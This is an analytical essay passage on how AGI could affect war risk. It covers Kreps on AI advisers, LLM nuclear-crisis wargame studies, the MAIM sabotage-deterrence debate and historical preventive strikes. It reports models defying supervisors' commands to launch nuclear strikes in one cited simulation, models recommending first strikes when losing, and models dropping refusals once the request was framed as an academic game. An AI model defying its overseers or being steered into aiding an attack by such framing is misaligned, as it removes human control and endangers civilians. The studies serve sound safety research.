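An AI that carries out every order could still argue against a bad one first. In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that this could make war less likely. Most crises escalate, she writes, because the two sides misread each other's signals, intentions or limits. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's plans and went through repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. An AGI could simulate how a rival would react to a blockade, or estimate the damage sanctions would do to the country imposing them, and warn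 leaders of consequences they had missed.

Kreps imagines governments and companies each running their own simulations but agreeing on common formats and tests. Rivals could keep their secrets, and even partial agreement about the likely results of a move would give diplomats a starting point for negotiation. She concludes that the long, uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself, so faster progress could be safer if rivals can see it happening.

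Kreps's argument depends on governments being able to follow one another's progress through published test results and the amount of computing power in use. She admits that such openness creates a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that is open about its AI may lose out to one that isn't. She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Brundage, writing in the same volume, expects AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is right, there is very little time to agree on common simulations.

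Better information can also make a controller either more or less likely to attack. In the nervous version of the game of mutual fear, a controller attacks if the rival's chance of striking seems higher than 10%. A good adviser prevents a war by showing a controller who believes the chance is 15% that it is 3%, but causes one by showing a controller who believes it is 5% that it is 20%. Good advice prevents wars that come from unfounded fear, and Kreps may well be right that most wars are of this kind, but it would not stop a declining state like the one in Powell's model from attacking.

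Leaders might get bad advice for other reasons too. Kreps herself notes that governments could rely too heavily on a flawed system, and that a small error early in a chain of decisions could grow. A rival would have a strong incentive to feed false information to the other side's AI adviser. Leaders could also choose AI advisers that agree with them, as they do with human ones.

### Language models in simulated crises

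Researchers have begun to test how current models behave as leaders and advisers. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the rival's next move. They then chose a public statement of intent and an action that did not have to match it. The thirty possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

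At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and in 76% the players threatened a strategic nuclear attack. They reached all-out nuclear war three times, once by choice and twice because the game's random accidents escalated an already extreme move. No model made a concession, even when it was losing badly. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side backed down only 25% of the time.

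In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and never won against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75%. A model that seems peaceful in ordinary tests might therefore recommend an attack when its controller is about to lose an AI race, which is when a first strike is most tempting.

One of Payne's scenarios was about the fear of a first strike. In one game, Claude observed that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. In another, Gemini launched an all-out nuclear attack by the fourth turn. Understanding the security dilemma can evidently help a player avoid it, but Claude did not always act on that understanding. In a different game, it described the same dilemma and then escalated massively to avoid looking weak.

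The rules of the game explain part of the violence. The side that escalates further on a turn gains territory, and enough territory wins the game. In some scenarios, the players were also told that their opportunity might not come again, which helps explain why they talked about acting before it was too late. The number of games is small, and Payne warns that newer models may behave differently.

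In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested something closer to a disarming first strike. Nine models each advised a fictional nuclear-armed country whose rival had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The country's leaders expected to win, and launching guaranteed victory. The prompt did not mention civilians or morality. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each of four models launched, first in English and then in Japanese. Each figure is based on thirty runs.

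| Model | Losing | Level | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90, 43 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97, 90 | 93, 17 | 40, 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 53, 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100, 100 | 100, 93 | 100, 97 |

Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the situation or language. Claude Opus never launched in English when its side was level or ahead but nearly always did when its side was losing. Powell's model predicts this pattern for states in decline. Tests in calm situations could therefore make an AI model look much safer than it is.

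The other models' restraint depended on details that should not matter. When an added instruction told Claude Sonnet to reason in English, it launched in 93% of runs even though its side was already winning. When the instruction specified Japanese instead, with the rest of the prompt still in English, it launched in 37%. Its reasoning in Japanese often raised moral costs that the prompt had not mentioned. Several models had refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all of them took part once Touchent presented the question as a move in an academic game. A controller who wanted help with a real attack could also present it as a game.

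Models are far less aggressive when asked a more varied set of questions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise real countries in 151 expert-written scenarios, about half of them on escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, and no model recommended using them in more than about 2%. For seven of the eight models, the rate was highest when advising North Korea. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at risk and mentioned a nuclear strike raised the rate for three models.

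Goals may matter more than the choice of model. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a border crisis between two nuclear powers, both played by AI. When the players could write their own moves and set their own aims, they found a way to avoid war, even after one side got new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the crisis ended in nuclear war. They ran each version only a few times and can't rule out other explanations. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing only the goals and the way players choose their moves.

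If they are right, advisers are less likely to restrain their controllers. An obedient AI takes its goal from the controller, so one ordered to win will look for ways to win. The adviser would be most useful to controllers who ask how to stay safe, but those controllers need the least restraint.

None of these games can show how human leaders would behave. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points out that models learn from a literature full of threats and shows of resolve, with little about accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons and keep their doubts private, so models can't learn from those doubts. Human leaders have gone more than eighty years without using a nuclear weapon in war, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of 95%.

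The games also do not test fully obedient AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a simulation in which models launched nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisors' commands. A fully obedient AI would not do that, and a much more capable one might give better advice.

The games also leave out the leader who receives the advice and can ask for it again. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, which asked each escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time to only 43% of the questions. If an adviser recommends a nuclear threat in one answer out of five, a leader who wants that recommendation and asks five times has a 67% chance of getting it at least once.

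## Threatening sabotage to prevent anyone from winning

Instead of waiting or attacking by surprise, a government that fears a rival's AI can announce that it will sabotage any project that comes close to dominance, and hope that it never has to. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, described such a policy and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

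### What would trigger sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival can control it. An uncontrolled superintelligence could harm everyone, and a controlled one could let its owner dominate everyone else. Other states would therefore disable the project before it was finished.

Solving alignment would remove the danger of an uncontrolled AI and so reduce support for sabotage. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that a project likely to lose control of its AI would alarm even its country's allies. Those allies would have much less to fear from an obedient AI, so a state that wanted to sabotage one might have to act alone.

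The clearest trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the research on better AI. This could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. AI that only assists human researchers would not count.

A state would start by spying on the project, then secretly interfere with its training runs. If that failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, at the most extreme, threats against targets unrelated to AI. The rival could back down at any step.

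Hendrycks and his co-authors also want states to make this arrangement more stable. Governments would discuss red lines in advance and explain how they would respond to each kind of project. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and would avoid fortifying them heavily. Later, they would let each other inspect data centres and check where advanced chips are. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a similar regime and says it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it. States could deliberately increase both abilities.

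MAIM is partly a prediction about what states will do and partly advice on what they should do. Oscar Delaney, writing for the think tank IAPS, estimated how likely the prediction is to hold if the United States leads in AI. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, Delaney gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplied together, these give the prediction about a 25% chance of holding. The estimate is rough, particularly because China's willingness to attack depends on whether it expects the United States to back down. But Hendrycks and his co-authors describe MAIM as the default outcome, and 25% is far lower than one would expect for a default.

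### Sabotage compared with nuclear retaliation

Mutual assured destruction works because each side could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption, but most such action would be preventive by the usual definitions.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective and find that MAIM has none of them to the same degree.

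| | Nuclear deterrence | Threats to sabotage AI |
|---|---|---|
| What calls for a response | A nuclear launch | Gradual progress with no obvious limit |
| Warning | States can see missiles coming | Projects can hide, and their abilities are hard to judge |
| Identifying the attacker | Clear | Hard, because AI could imitate another country's hackers |
| Ability to respond after being attacked | Very likely to survive | Unknown |
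| Effect of the response | Almost certainly devastating | Uncertain, because the owner can rebuild |
| Risk that the technology escapes control | Low | Serious |
| Shared understanding of the rules | Strong | Weak so far |

Obedient AI would improve only the sixth row.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the standards of a different kind of deterrence. A state that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it would never learn who was responsible, and the saboteur doesn't need to survive an attack first. This addresses the point about identifying attackers fairly well, but it doesn't address retaliation by the victim, who may be able to guess who did it.

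Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If China believed the United States might respond this way, it might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar warnings by American generals as proof that vague threats can deter. But those warnings deter serious cyberattacks on the United States. An effective attack on American AI might well count as one, so MAIM becomes less credible the better this nuclear deterrence works.

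In Tan's model of a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance of disarming the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of the attack. If π is 0.1, D is 1,000 and I is 1, the prize must be worth more than 9,010, and doubling the damage roughly doubles that figure. In Tan's AGI race, by contrast, the damage cancels out because both states suffer it. Sabotage would reintroduce damage that only the racing state suffers. Whether this is enough to stop a race depends on how large and how certain that damage is.

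### Sabotage that only delays a project

The owner of a sabotaged project can usually start again. In *Refining MAIM*, a MIRI essay that gives only his own views, David Abecassis argues that developers could restart a spoiled training run or return to an earlier copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. Abecassis has often seen the American and Chinese sides sabotage each other in tabletop exercises about AI. This slowed both projects, but he had not yet seen sabotage or even missile strikes stop AI development in an exercise.

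If failure is the only penalty, sabotage has to be extremely reliable to deter a bid for dominance. Suppose a state spends 1 on a bid that is worth 50 if it succeeds. If sabotage would stop the bid with probability q, its expected value is 50(1 − q) − 1, so it is worthwhile unless q is at least 98%. If sabotage works half the time, the bid is still worth 24. To deter it, rivals would have to threaten a further loss of more than 24, almost half the value of dominance. Abecassis expects this problem to push states towards threatening targets unrelated to AI, which would be much more likely to lead to war.

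Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published within days of the original paper, add that a state loses its programme whether it obeys the threat and stops the programme itself or carries on and is successfully sabotaged, but that if it carries on, the sabotage might fail.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a rival determined to go ahead. Protecting its project would take the rival's money and effort away from research. The rival might also choose a less dangerous way of developing AI. If it ignored several limited attacks and refused to negotiate, other states would at least know what it wanted. These benefits would slow a race and help states learn more about it, but they don't show that the threat would prevent one.

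A defender of MAIM gave a better answer in the discussion under Wildeford and Delaney's article. The danger to a state comes from the gap between its AI and its rival's, so an attack that delays the leader by a few months may be enough. Even stealing the leader's model would help, because it would narrow the gap. This argument works if only the follower uses sabotage. But in the exercises Abecassis describes, both sides used it, and a leader with better AI would probably be better at sabotage too.

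A more fundamental objection is that mutual restraint might not be stable under MAIM. If superintelligence has almost unlimited value to whoever gets it first, any chance of success justifies racing, whatever the rival does. Sabotaging the rival would also be better than holding back.

This objection depends on how large the prize is. A government that put an infinite value on anything would accept a nuclear war for the slightest chance of getting it, but real governments have been more cautious. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who doubt that racing would bring lasting dominance, assign each state a payoff of 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Racing alone is then no better than mutual restraint, so even unreliable sabotage would help discourage it. If sabotage had a 20% chance of leaving the lone racer with nothing, racing alone would be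 worth 2.4, and each state would do better to hold back as long as the other did. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also conclude that mutual restraint is rational for both the United States and China.

A threat of sabotage can keep the peace if superintelligence offers only a modest advantage, but states would be unlikely to risk a war to prevent one. If a government believes that superintelligence brings total victory, it will be willing to sabotage its rival, but a rival with the same belief will be willing to race despite the threat.

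### Knowing when a rival has crossed the line

A saboteur also has to know what its rival is doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that this would be very difficult. Spies could easily overlook better algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with R1, a strong model developed with much less computing power than its American competitors used. Progress may also come in sudden bursts and from many laboratories at different sites. Spying on these laboratories can cause a crisis, because the information a government needs to monitor a rival could also help it overtake that rival.

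A state could attack a harmless project or miss a real bid for dominance, and either mistake could be disastrous. In Arnold's example, China buys large numbers of chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, and the United States mistakes this for a rush to superintelligence. Such false alarms would be common even with good spying. Suppose 5 of 100 large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and spies identify 90% of these but also flag 10% of the harmless projects. On average, they would flag 4.5 real bids and 9.5 harmless projects, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be false. A state that waited for better evidence would attack fewer harmless projects but miss more real bids.

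Developers could also approach full automation so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Abecassis adds that such a late red line would leave little time to respond if the final stage took only days or weeks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections, but Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs a credible threat to demand inspections and needs those inspections to tell when to carry out the threat. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) proposes threatening trade restrictions instead, which the United States could impose without knowing exactly what was happening inside a Chinese laboratory.

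In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that under most forecasts, months or years would pass between full automation and superintelligence. If those forecasts are wrong, states could agree on an earlier red line. They also deny that a red line has to be precise. Laws often require people to act "reasonably" without defining the word, and still influence behaviour. States can clarify a vague threat through talks, or through a small attack that shows the rival it has gone too far.

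A threat can deter without a precise limit, but the main difficulty is finding out what the rival has done, and a vague limit doesn't help with that. If hackers shut down a country's power grid, everyone can see that something has happened, even if nobody had defined how much damage would bring retaliation. A company, however, could automate its research without any sign that outsiders could recognise. Small attacks meant as warnings may also be misread, because the victim of covert sabotage may blame a software fault or the wrong country.

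An earlier red line would be easier to monitor. Abecassis suggests limits on the manufacture of advanced chips or on how much computing power anyone may concentrate in one place. These would give states more time to respond, but they would also delay some of the benefits of AI. They may be needed soon, because if the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, developers could reach full automation in 2027, before governments have agreed on any red line.

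### Hardened projects and early attacks

MAIM also requires AI projects to remain easy to sabotage, and for now many probably are. In July 2026, the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking control of two employees' accounts, according to *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026). Hendrycks and Khoja note that the largest data centres would be difficult to move underground because they need so much equipment and give off so much heat. The supply chain for advanced chips also has weak points that a powerful state could block for months or years.

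Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that better security could leave missiles as the only way to threaten a leading AI project. The project could use thousands of AIs to find and repair flaws in its software, and its government could guard the buildings. If these measures stopped cyberattacks and covert sabotage, a rival government might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that the project's most advanced AI was there. It would then risk a nuclear war without destroying that AI.

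Bombing may not work. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats the RAND commentary's argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A race to superintelligence might depend on far fewer sites, but the attacker would have to know which ones.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states should avoid extensive fortification, because rivals could see it as a serious escalation. Fortifying a project would also slow it down. The advice is sound if everyone accepts MAIM, but following it would leave a government's most valuable technology open to attack. Criminals, terrorists and spies could exploit many of the same weaknesses. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take the opposite view in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* and recommend making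 the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr agrees.

States also have a reason to attack before a rival can fortify its data centres. Suppose a state learns that its rival is about to start fortifying, but won't know for another year whether the rival is seeking dominance. The state would lose 100 if the rival achieved dominance, and 20 from the crisis after any sabotage. Sabotage has a 70% chance of working now and a 30% chance once the data centres are fortified. If r is the probability that the rival is seeking dominance, the state's expected loss is 20 + 30r if it attacks now, and 90r if it waits and attacks only if the rival is seeking dominance. Attacking now is therefore better if r is above one third. If the rival didn't fortify, the expected loss from waiting would be only 50r, which is never more than the expected loss from attacking now.

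Mazarr says that MAIM inverts the logic of mutual assured destruction, because protecting an AI project makes the rival more anxious, whereas protecting missiles in the Cold War made both sides safer. A government that knew its missiles would survive had less reason to launch them in a hurry.

Rehman and colleagues warn that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side searching the other's AI programme for signs of danger. Arnold describes how this could spiral, as it does between Schelling's householder and burglar, until a state close to superintelligence attacks because it expects its rival to attack.

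Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of these dangers but blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM. They argue that governments would spy on one another and prepare sabotage anyway. A state with weak AI, such as Russia, might even prefer a full preventive war if it could neither disrupt the leading projects nor steal their models. They think the situation is less dangerous when states have milder forms of attack available and some agreement about when to use them. This is their strongest reply, because critics who point out that MAIM is risky still have to show that a race without it would be safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, for example, can't tell whether MAIM or a race without it would carry the greater risk of nuclear escalation, and they don't reject deterrence outright.

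But an announced policy could add dangers. A leader who had promised to stop a rival's project would lose credibility by doing nothing, even if the evidence was poor. Officials who had prepared an attack would also have more influence in a crisis than those who had only a vague plan.

Leaders might also ignore the policy when it was time to act. Rendall and colleagues suspect that many policymakers would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over seemingly harmless research. They think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. After all, the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis over a smaller change in the balance of power than superintelligence might bring.

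### Whether the threat removes the reason to strike

The best argument for MAIM is that it could make surprise attacks less frightening. If every project stays well short of dominance, the worst likely attack would ruin some equipment and set a project back a few months. In the game of mutual fear, this could raise the risk of attack that a controller tolerates before striking first from about 1% to perhaps 50%. Controllers who were moderately suspicious of one another could then coexist for some time.

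That benefit disappears once a state suspects that a rival has a secret project close to success, because the worst outcome is again total defeat. States would need reliable inspections to prevent such suspicions, and some assurance that a state that stopped at the red line would not be attacked. A threat gives a rival little reason to stop if the rival expects an attack either way, and false alarms would make that expectation reasonable.

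Even with inspections, MAIM might not last, because better algorithms and chips would leave less for inspectors to see and for saboteurs to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect deterrence only to slow AI down for a while. Hendrycks and Khoja also see MAIM as temporary, but think it would give states some years to build a system they could verify.

In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that the United States must make its position on rivals' destabilising AI projects clear for MAIM to work. Doing so before reliable inspections exist would make preventive attack official US policy. The attack might begin with a sabotaged training run instead of a bomb, which is a real improvement, but the government would still be striking a rival that had not attacked it, on uncertain evidence. With inspections and a believable promise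 to leave compliant states alone, the threat could remove much of the reason to strike first. That effect would come mostly from the inspections and the promise, with sabotage as the penalty for breaking the agreement.

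## What states have done and are being urged to prepare

Several times since 1945, a state able to attack a rival's nuclear programme has had to decide whether to do so before the rival got much stronger. Nuclear weapons differ from AI in important ways, but these decisions show how leaders behaved when they thought an enemy was about to become far more dangerous.

### The American nuclear monopoly

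The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. In Powell's model of shifting power, a state should be most tempted to fight when its advantage is large and certain to shrink, as the American advantage was. Some Americans saw it that way, including Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project. He wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make nuclear weapons before that country became a threat.

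President Truman never adopted this policy, partly because an attack would probably not have won the war. The United States had about a dozen bombs in 1947 and about fifty in 1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. In May 1949, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned attack on seventy Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but would not by itself bring surrender. American leaders also thought they had more time. In September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for it.

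Calls for preventive war grew louder after the United States lost its nuclear monopoly. In August 1950, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. Soon afterwards, the head of the Air War College told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet nuclear sites in a week if ordered to. The government disowned Matthews's speech, and the air force suspended the general. NSC-68, a secret policy review from that spring, had already rejected preventive war, partly because a surprise attack would probably not make the Soviet Union give in and partly because many Americans would find it repugnant.

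In 1953, President Eisenhower also privately asked his secretary of state whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. His government formally rejected the idea in late 1954. By then the United States had well over a thousand nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had perhaps a tenth as many. This refusal is better evidence of restraint than Truman's, because the United States could have done far more damage than in Truman's time and would have suffered far less than it would a few years later.

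Two differences between Truman's situation and that of an AI controller would make an attack more tempting for the controller. Truman had few bombs because each took a long time to make, whereas a controller could copy a working AGI onto as many computers as it had. The Soviet Union was also becoming an equal, which the United States could survive, while a rival with superintelligence might become a permanent master. A third difference would make an attack less tempting, because China has hundreds of nuclear weapons with which to retaliate and the Soviet Union of 1948 had none.

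### China's bomb

The Kennedy administration seriously considered ways to stop China from getting nuclear weapons. In July 1963, Kennedy told Averell Harriman, who was negotiating a test ban in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, then argued for leaving the programme alone. He said a small Chinese arsenal would barely change the balance of power, because China would know that using it meant devastation. He added that bombing might miss sites American intelligence had not found, and would at best delay the programme by a few years. On 15 September 1964, the president's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. They still wanted to ask the Soviet Union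 about joint action, but the Soviets again declined, and China tested its bomb a month later.

American intelligence had misjudged China's nuclear programme even though satellites were photographing its main sites. Analysts expected China to use plutonium and thought the test would probably come after the end of 1964. China instead used enriched uranium from a plant that the analysts didn't think was ready. An attack based on their estimates could have missed an important part of the programme.

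The Soviet Union may have come closer to attacking. In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese soldiers had fought over an island in the Ussuri River, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. It is still unclear whether Moscow was considering an attack or trying to frighten China into negotiating. The American government said publicly that a wider war would concern it deeply. The Soviet and Chinese premiers met in September and agreed to talks, but China's leaders left Beijing in October because they feared that the Soviet negotiators' arrival would be cover for a surprise attack. The kind of fear Schelling described therefore stayed very high for months without either side starting a general war.

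American officials were willing to tolerate a Chinese bomb in 1964 because they expected it to matter little, whereas people who fear a rival's AGI expect it to matter a great deal. The officials could also ask another superpower for help, but no third country could now do much to stop either the United States or China. Their restraint turned out well, since President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after China's first nuclear test. But nobody in 1964 could have been sure of that outcome, and a controller deciding whether to tolerate a rival's AGI would have to rely on similar hopes about the rival's future leaders.

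### Attacks that went ahead

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed that Iraq would use the reactor to make a bomb and that Saddam Hussein would use the bomb on Israel. Begin wanted to attack before the reactor started running, because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Iraq was at war with Iran and could do little to retaliate. The UN Security Council, including the United States, condemned the raid.

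The raid destroyed the reactor, but Iraq then began a much larger secret effort to enrich uranium. Inspectors learned how far it had progressed only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians disagree about whether Iraq would have been closer to a bomb by then if Israel had not bombed the reactor.

In 2007, Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor in the desert, apparently with North Korean help, and asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. American intelligence was confident that the building was a reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because it had found no plant for extracting plutonium. Bush declined. Israel destroyed the building that September and didn't publicly admit it until 2018. The silence let Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, deny that he had lost anything important, so he was under less pressure to retaliate. Syria did not rebuild. A state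 that secretly sabotaged an AI project might hope for the same outcome, but thousands of engineers and customers could notice a ruined data centre.

Bush had been less cautious about Iraq. A RAND study of preemptive and preventive strategy recounts that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, American leaders promised to strike potential adversaries before they attacked. In 2003, they invaded Iraq over nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. They made this mistake even though the United States had watched Iraq for more than a decade and inspectors had recently been inside the country.

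Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. It called the attack preemptive, although American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a bomb. The United States joined nine days later and dropped its heaviest conventional bombs on the buried enrichment plant at Fordow. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar after giving warning, and a ceasefire followed. An early American assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later said the delay was up to two years. International inspectors could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and less than a year later the United States was attacking Iran again.

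None of the countries that suffered these attacks had nuclear weapons, and each was weaker than its attacker. American leaders held back from attacking the Soviet Union and China, even before those countries had nuclear weapons. The likely rivals over AGI are two nuclear-armed great powers, so this record suggests they would hold back too.

Great powers were less careful before the nuclear age. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have resorted to preventive war when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. In 1914, for example, German generals expected Russia to complete its rearmament by about 1917 and thought war would be better sooner than later. Historians dispute how much this fear contributed to the First World War, but the generals' thinking shows that serious people can find the case for preventive war convincing when the enemy is a great power. The restraint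 since 1945 may owe more to nuclear weapons than to wiser leaders, and might not last if AI made those weapons less frightening.

AI would also be a much harder target than a reactor, which is one large building with few uses and takes years to replace. A data centre may serve banks and hospitals as well as an AGI project, and engineers can restore a damaged model from a copy elsewhere if they have enough chips to run it. A president with Bush's doubts about attacking Syria's reactor would have many more about attacking a data centre. After an attack, a state could probably continue an AI project in secret more easily than Iraq could continue its work with uranium.

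### What would make an attack over AI likely

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AGI would change this pattern. Their framework, developed at RAND, has four variables. The table illustrates each with an example from the nuclear cases.

| Variable | What would favour an attack over AI | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|
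| The expected shift in power | Leaders expect a large, fast and lasting advantage for the rival | American officials expected a small Chinese arsenal to change little |
| How well preventive action would work | The project depends on a few vulnerable sites | Iraq relied on a single reactor in 1981 |
| What preventive action would cost | The attacker expects to avoid a general war | The Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe, but Syria could do little to Israel |
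| Whether conflict seems inevitable | Leaders expect the rival to attack or make extreme demands once it is stronger | Begin expected Saddam Hussein to use a bomb on Israel |

A low value on one variable can cancel high values on the others. As a rough illustration, suppose that a leader would lose 100 if a rival used AGI to dominate the country. The leader thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival's AGI will be powerful enough, a 50% chance that the rival would then use it this way, and a 40% chance that an attack would prevent it. Attacking then reduces the expected loss by 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10. If the expected loss from attacking, including the risk of war, is 30, the leader doesn't attack.

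If the leader becomes 90% sure that the AGI will be powerful enough and 90% sure that the rival will abuse it, the expected saving rises to about 32 and attacking looks worthwhile, even if the rival's project hasn't changed. The rival could deter the leader again by spreading its work over more sites. If that cut the attack's chance of success to 20%, the saving would fall to about 16.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to wage preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions. Other writers are much readier to expect an attack, and the proponents of MAIM are near the opposite extreme.

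The conclusion about monopolies fits the framework. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, so the value of a monopoly is less speculative. It may also have better means of attack than the state trying to catch up, and could expect to suffer less from retaliation. However, the clearest historical example is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, and the United States did not go to war to keep it. That case counts only weakly against the prediction, because Truman's weapons could not have delivered the quick victory with few losses that a state with AGI might expect.

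A low risk of attack is also less reassuring if it lasts. A 1% chance each year would add up to about 39% over fifty years, although the total would be far lower if the danger is concentrated in a short transition.

### What leaders believe

According to the RAND paper, a preventive attack is more likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and more likely still if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI instead spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, as most technologies do, the side that is behind can expect to catch up and has less reason to risk an attack.

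Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes in *Import AI 430* (2025) that most people would want to tell policymakers how powerful AI may become. But a government that believed this would be more likely to attack, so persuading leaders to take AGI seriously could raise the risk of war. Keeping them ignorant seems worse, though. Leaders who had never thought about AGI might first learn of its importance from an intelligence report that a rival was about to finish building one, and would then have no time to look for a safer response.

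Perry World House expects preventive and preemptive conflict over AGI to be unlikely if policymakers accept its view that AGI would not bring easy victories. Conflict could still break out even if that view is correct, because leaders act on what they think AGI can do. In 2003, a mistaken belief about Iraq's weapons was enough to lead the United States to invade.

American leaders already talk as if much depends on winning the AI race. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a crash programme to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is determined to race to superintelligence. A slogan is weak evidence of what a president would risk war for, but the contrast suggests American leaders may be closer than Chinese ones to the beliefs RAND considers dangerous.

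These beliefs could change quickly if a rival's AI began visibly improving itself. Until then, Rendall and colleagues note, complacency about superintelligence may lower the risk of preventive war, but it may also lead governments to neglect the danger of losing control of AI. Another RAND paper, listed in Spanish as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, argues that uncertainty about what AGI will do could make leaders fear the worst, but could also make them reluctant to take great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

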